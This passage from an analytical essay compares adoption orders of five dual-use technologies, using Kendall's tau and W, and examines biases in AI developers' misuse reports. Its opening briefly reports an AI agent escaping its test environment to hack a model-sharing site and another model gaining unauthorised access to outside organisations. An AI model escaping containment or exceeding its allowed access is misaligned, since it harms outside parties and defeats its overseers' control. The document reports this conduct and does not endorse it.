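Rules can arrive too late, which is the pacing problem, but they can also arrive early and target the wrong thing. The AI Act's first enforcement test may be an example. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

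The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that requests had gone out and that they covered security, but did not name the recipients.

Lawyers described a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but nobody meant these agents to leave the laboratory. Legislators presumably expected a model to endanger the public only after its release. If the lawyers are right, Europe's main AI law does not cover the incidents, even though it came into force two years before them.

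The AI Office at least had a legal basis for asking questions, and the ban on sexual images shows that the EU can fill a gap in about a year once it notices one. The EU may find it harder to notice problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

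## Comparing the five orders and the evidence behind them

Most actor classes have several possible dates for each technology, and choosing freely among them could produce almost any order. The table below therefore applies the same rules to all five technologies. Where a technology has several versions, the dates are for the one that every class could have used for its own purposes, so cryptography means public-key methods and drones means hobby and consumer models. Suspected first uses and covert military units both count. For regulators, the table uses the date of the first new rule aimed at the technology in general, even if it applied to only one city or country.

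| Technology | Stage | Militaries | Hobbyists | Criminals | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | First use | By 1987 | 1991 | By 1996 | Late 1990s |
| | Routine use | Late 1980s | Mid-1990s | About 2008 | Late 1990s |
| Computer networks | First use | 1971 | 1973 | Early 1980s | 1978 |
| | Routine use | 1983 | Early 1980s | Mid-1990s | 1986 |
| Drones | First use | 2014 | 1930s | January 2009 | January 2010 |
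| | Routine use | 2022 | By 2012 | 2012–2014 | 2016 |
| Synthetic biology | First use | 1970s | 2008 | None known | February 1977 |
| | Routine use | 1980s | About 2010 | None known | Late 1970s |
| Generative AI | First use | June 2019 | 2015 | March 2019 | January 2023 |
| | Routine use | 2022 | January 2018 | 2023 | June 2023 |

The weakest entries are the Soviet military's first use of genetic engineering and the two suspected uses of generative AI in 2019.

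### Reversed pairs

The claimed order makes six claims, one for each pair of classes. Let *d* be the number of pairs that arrived in the opposite order to the one claimed. The statistician Maurice Kendall's τ (tau) turns that count into a score:

**τ = 1 − 2*d*/6**

A perfect match scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and an order with half its pairs reversed scores 0. With drones, hobbyists came first, followed by criminals, regulators and militaries. All three pairs that include militaries are reversed and the other three are as claimed, so *d* = 3 and τ = 0.

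| Technology | Order of first use | *d* | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Militaries, hobbyists, criminals, regulators | 0 | 1 |
| Computer networks | Militaries, hobbyists, regulators, criminals | 1 | 0.67 |
| Drones | Hobbyists, criminals, regulators, militaries | 3 | 0 |
| Synthetic biology | Militaries, regulators, hobbyists, (criminals) | 2 | 0.33 |
| Generative AI | Hobbyists, criminals, militaries, regulators | 2 | 0.33 |

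If the order were fixed, *d* would be 0 every time, but it is 0 only for cryptography. Computer networks come close, with one reversed pair, but a near match is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders, one has no reversed pairs and three have exactly one (a swap of two neighbours), so a random order has at most one reversed pair with probability 4/24, or one in six. Among five random orders, the chance of at least one such match is about 60%, and the chance of at least two, as here, is about 20%.

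The five orders combined provide stronger evidence. Eight of the 30 pairs are reversed, compared with an average of 15 for random orders. Five independent random orders would produce eight or fewer reversals only 2.3% of the time. With these dates, the claimed order is more accurate than guessing, but it still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Hobbyists came before criminals in all five cases, although in synthetic biology this is only because no criminals have appeared. Militaries and hobbyists each came before regulators in four cases. Militaries came before hobbyists, militaries before criminals, and criminals before regulators in only three cases each.

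The score doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. The three months between the first suspected criminal and military uses of generative AI count the same as the 31 years between the Cambridge ordinance on genetic engineering and the first DIYbio group.

### Agreement among the five orders

τ compares each order with the claimed one, but the five might instead agree on some other order. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree with each other, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

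To calculate W, we rank the classes from 1 to 4 for each technology and add up each class's five ranks. Identical orders would give totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20, while orders with no overall pattern would give totals close to the average of 12.5. S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and 12.5. W is S divided by its maximum possible value, which is 125 for five technologies and four classes.

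| Class | Ranks, in the order of the table above | Total | Squared difference from 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries | 1, 1, 4, 1, 3 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Hobbyists | 2, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 9 | 12.25 |
| Criminals | 3, 4, 2, 4, 2 | 15 | 6.25 |
| Regulators | 4, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 16 | 12.25 |

The squared differences add up to 37, so W is 37/125, or about 0.30, which is weak agreement. Five random orders have an average W of 0.2 and reach 0.30 or more slightly over a fifth of the time.

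Based on the totals, militaries and hobbyists tend to be early, and criminals and regulators tend to be late. The totals within each pair differ by one point, with hobbyists ahead of militaries, contrary to the claimed order.

Calculating W requires a rank for every class in each technology. The only gap is in synthetic biology, which criminals are not known to have adopted. They rank last there because the other three classes have adopted it. Leaving synthetic biology out avoids the problem but reduces the evidence to four technologies. The maximum value of S then falls to 80, and W is 34/80, or 0.43, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings.

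### Changing one date at a time

Several of the dates are open to dispute. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed date | New order for that technology | Reversed pairs out of 30 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 8 | 0.30 |
| Cryptography: regulators in 1954, under the general export rule | Regulators, militaries, hobbyists, criminals | 11 | 0.17 |
| Drones: criminals in 2011, when officials first detected smuggling | Hobbyists, regulators, criminals, militaries | 9 | 0.30 |
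| Drones: regulators in December 2015, with the US rules | Hobbyists, criminals, militaries, regulators | 7 | 0.41 |
| Synthetic biology: militaries after February 1977 | Regulators, militaries, hobbyists, criminals | 9 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic biology: criminals in 2001, with the illegal cotton seed | Militaries, regulators, criminals, hobbyists | 9 | 0.22 |
| Generative AI: militaries in July 2023, counting regular forces only | Hobbyists, criminals, regulators, militaries | 9 | 0.22 |

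Whether to count the 1954 export rule makes the largest difference, and the claimed order's apparent success depends heavily on that choice. Counting the rule creates three reversed pairs in the one order that had matched perfectly, and W falls below the random average. The total of 11 reversed pairs is also unremarkable, since random orders do at least that well about one time in seven.

Combining changes can erase the pattern. Using the 1954 rule, the 2011 smuggling date and a later Soviet experiment, and counting only regular forces, reverses 14 of the 30 pairs, about as many as chance would. Other choices strengthen the case for the claimed order. Treating the Kettering Bug and the DJI Phantom as one technology, for example, leaves drones with at most one reversed pair instead of three.

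When actors are ranked by routine use, the order changes mainly because criminals move later. They come last in cryptography, computer networks and synthetic biology, and the dates can't separate them from regulators in generative AI. Drones are the only case where criminals clearly became routine users before regulators routinely applied a rule, and that depends on using the American date. Nine of the 30 pairs are reversed and two are undecided: criminals and regulators in generative AI, and militaries and hobbyists in computer networks. With a standard correction for ties, W is about 0.38.

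Regulators do well on this measure partly because a rule counts as routine from the day it takes effect, when it applies to everyone it covers, whereas a crime becomes routine only after it has become profitable and spread from one gang to others. The comparison still matters to a government deciding how long it can wait, because routine crime does most of the harm.

### What AI developers can see

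The older technologies are documented in archives, court cases and memoirs. The evidence on generative AI is newer and comes largely from companies with a stake in the subject.

An insurer and a news agency, not AI developers' threat reports, brought the two 2019 cases to light. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) dates the start of the company's public threat reporting to February 2024, almost five years after the suspected voice fraud. Other early cases may have gone unreported because no insurer disclosed them. For later uses, such as attacks run by AI agents, developers' reports supply most of the evidence about which class is ahead.

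A developer sees only its own users. When Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, it acknowledged that it could observe only the use of Claude, though it thought the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models too. OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024, but learned that the same actor was behind an operation on Claude only when Anthropic published its findings. OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek's models, but it couldn't tell whether they had done so.

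OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that harmful activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work. A group may therefore first appear in one company's records long after it started with another company's model. This makes covert units and criminals look like later adopters than they were, but hardly changes the dates for hobbyists and regulators, who act in public.

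Regional limits on access may strengthen the effect. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, and Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so state hackers in those countries have a reason to start with models that American investigators can't observe. The records are therefore likely to lag most for the states that American companies most want to catch.

### Striking cases and marketing

Developers select which cases to publish. Anthropic described its September 2026 cases as the most "notable and novel" it had identified. Choosing novel cases is a reasonable way to find first uses but a poor way to find routine ones, because a company has little reason to write about another request for help with an ordinary scam email. Dates for routine crime are therefore likely to be too late.

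Security firms had the same habit before generative AI. *A tale of two cybers* examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. It found that few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and exiled dissidents, and that those few concentrated on prominent victims and attackers. It attributes this to firms using free reports to advertise paid services. Technically impressive accounts of attacks on rich or powerful targets attract customers, whereas small charities can't afford the services.

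This bias distorts the apparent order of adoption in two ways. Governments do much of the spying on dissidents, so ignoring those victims makes covert units seem to adopt later than they did. Firms also prefer to report a sophisticated attack on a ministry rather than a petty fraud, which makes criminals seem to adopt later than they did. The net effect on the comparison between militaries and criminals is unclear.

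The study's findings may not apply fully to AI developers, which mainly sell models rather than protection from hackers. Anthropic's September publication did cover the surveillance of dissidents. But AI developers have their own reasons to seek attention. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed the disclosure of the 2025 espionage campaign as "a marketing stunt".

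Most academic criticism was about how much the AI had done. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and described the campaign as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but the AI's coordination of them was new. If Ajao and Mitrokotsa are right, September 2025 may be too early a date for attacks run mostly by AI, but the campaign would still be good evidence that covert units were using it.

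Even a careful reader can't check such figures, because only Anthropic had the logs. The day after publication, the company found and corrected an error in the attack's stated speed, changing it from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Developers can also gain by appearing safe. In October 2025 OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new abilities, and estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Both statements may well be true, but they serve OpenAI's interests as much as an alarming report serves those of a company selling security products. This incentive mostly affects how dangerous a use appears. It affects the date assigned to that use only when the date depends on whether AI did enough of the work to count.

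### Delays before disclosure

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and announced it two months later, on 13 November. Its September 2026 publication covered activity it had disrupted since December 2025, so some cases became public about nine months after Anthropic disrupted them. Guru and colleagues published their analysis of 832 banned accounts in June 2026, between two and fifteen months after the activity. By contrast, Check Point described the first forum posts about ChatGPT malware within weeks, and governments usually publish a rule before it takes effect.

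The table dates each case by when the activity took place, so these delays do not affect the dates of public cases, but they do hide recent ones. A new kind of attack from autumn 2026 might not be public yet, and spies are more likely than regulators to have produced it.

Governments can keep secrets for much longer than companies. GCHQ kept one for 27 years, and a secret AI project from 2018 would stay hidden until 2045 if it were kept for as long.

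Undiscovered early use could more easily change the order of two groups if their first known uses were close together. A covert unit that used generative AI just over three months before the suspected LinkedIn spy would have preceded the first known criminals, so the order of those two groups could easily change. To precede hobbyists, an army or intelligence service would have needed a text generator before 2015, when the methods were new and academics were publishing them openly. That is possible, but the army or service would have had to keep the secret for longer and have a greater technical lead.

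### Forums and models without logs

Research on open forums avoids some of the companies' incentives, but it misses private groups and state hackers. Hughes and colleagues note that some of the communities they study may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. These gaps make criminals look like later adopters than they were. Forum research also can't show whether criminals or militaries came first, because it doesn't cover militaries.

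The team kept only threads started since November 2022, so its work also can't show any earlier criminal use, such as the suspected frauds of 2019 and 2020.

Other academic work fills little of the gap. Hughes and colleagues reviewed it and found many purely theoretical papers, laboratory tests of what a model could be made to do, and collections of cases from security firms and the trade press. A reader who finds the same attack in a company report, three newspapers and two academic papers may think six sources agree, when all six rely on the company.

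Open-weight models are even harder to study, because nobody keeps a central log of how people use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests some substitutes, including hidden marks that identify a model's output or models derived from it, and monitoring of altered copies that people share publicly. Developers can also infer how people use downloaded models from abuse of similar hosted ones.

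Each substitute reveals least about the users who matter most here. Hidden marks are harder to preserve when users can alter the model. Monitoring shared copies finds hobbyists who publish their work, but not an army that keeps its copy on an internal network. Inferring from hosted models assumes that their users behave like users of open-weight models, but some people choose open weights because nobody is watching. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that even tracking how far open-weight models have spread can be difficult.

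Open weights therefore make the recorded adoption dates of militaries and criminals later than the actual ones, as secrecy does in general. If militaries started earlier than the records show, the count of reversed pairs makes "militaries first" look weaker than it is. If criminals started earlier, the count makes the claim that they precede regulators look too weak, and the claims that militaries and hobbyists precede criminals look too strong.

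Only the claim that hobbyists adopt before criminals held for all five technologies. This bias also favours that claim, because criminals who hide their use may enter the record late. For generative AI, they would have had to hide it for about four years to reverse the order. The order is less certain for cryptography, where the date for criminals comes from cases that police had handled by 1996. A technically skilled offender could have installed PGP the week it came out in 1991 without any investigator noticing.

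### Five famous technologies

Cryptography, the internet, drones, synthetic biology and generative AI are the examples people usually give of dual-use technology, not a random sample. A technology tends to become a famous example after several groups have used it, or after people have feared that they would. Fewer books are written about technologies that criminals ignored for decades. The sample therefore probably includes too few cases in which a group did not adopt the technology, which makes criminals look like more reliable adopters than they are.

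The choice of cases also favours technologies that ordinary people could eventually afford. Stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons would have given different results, because states adopted both, no hobbyist or gang is known to have either, and governments restrict access to them. More cases like these would strengthen the claim that militaries come before hobbyists and criminals but weaken the claim that regulators come last. More cases like dynamite might weaken the first claim. The total of eight reversed pairs therefore depends on which technologies are included, and nobody has a list of all dual-use technologies from which to draw a fair sample.

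First-use dates also make large classes look quicker to adopt, because the date for a class is that of its earliest member. There are perhaps millions of hobbyists but only about 200 governments. Suppose that each hobbyist has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a new technology in a given year, and each army has a one-in-a-hundred chance. With five million hobbyists and 200 armies, we would expect five hobbyists and two armies to try it in the first year, although each army is 10,000 times as likely to do so as each hobbyist. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect, which is one reason to look at routine use as well.

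Finally, the five cases are not independent. Nearly all the criminal uses of generative AI described so far run over the internet. Fraudsters using a chatbot in 2023 already had victims online, ways to receive money and forums where they could compare methods. Fraudsters on the early networks did not have these until the mid-1990s. The internet is linked less directly to two other cases, since PGP spread abroad over it and amateurs developed their drone autopilots on a website.

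Related cases provide less information than independent ones. If the results for each pair of technologies had a correlation of 0.25 (another invented figure), the five would provide as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5 independent cases when estimating an average. The 2.3% probability calculated earlier assumes that the five are independent, so it makes the evidence for the claimed order look stronger than it is.

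However, actors can adopt linked technologies in different orders. Computer networks and generative AI are the most closely connected pair here, yet their orders differ on three of the six claims. The military helped to build the first large network, but once the public could use its successor, hobbyists and criminals could adopt a new technology before any army did.
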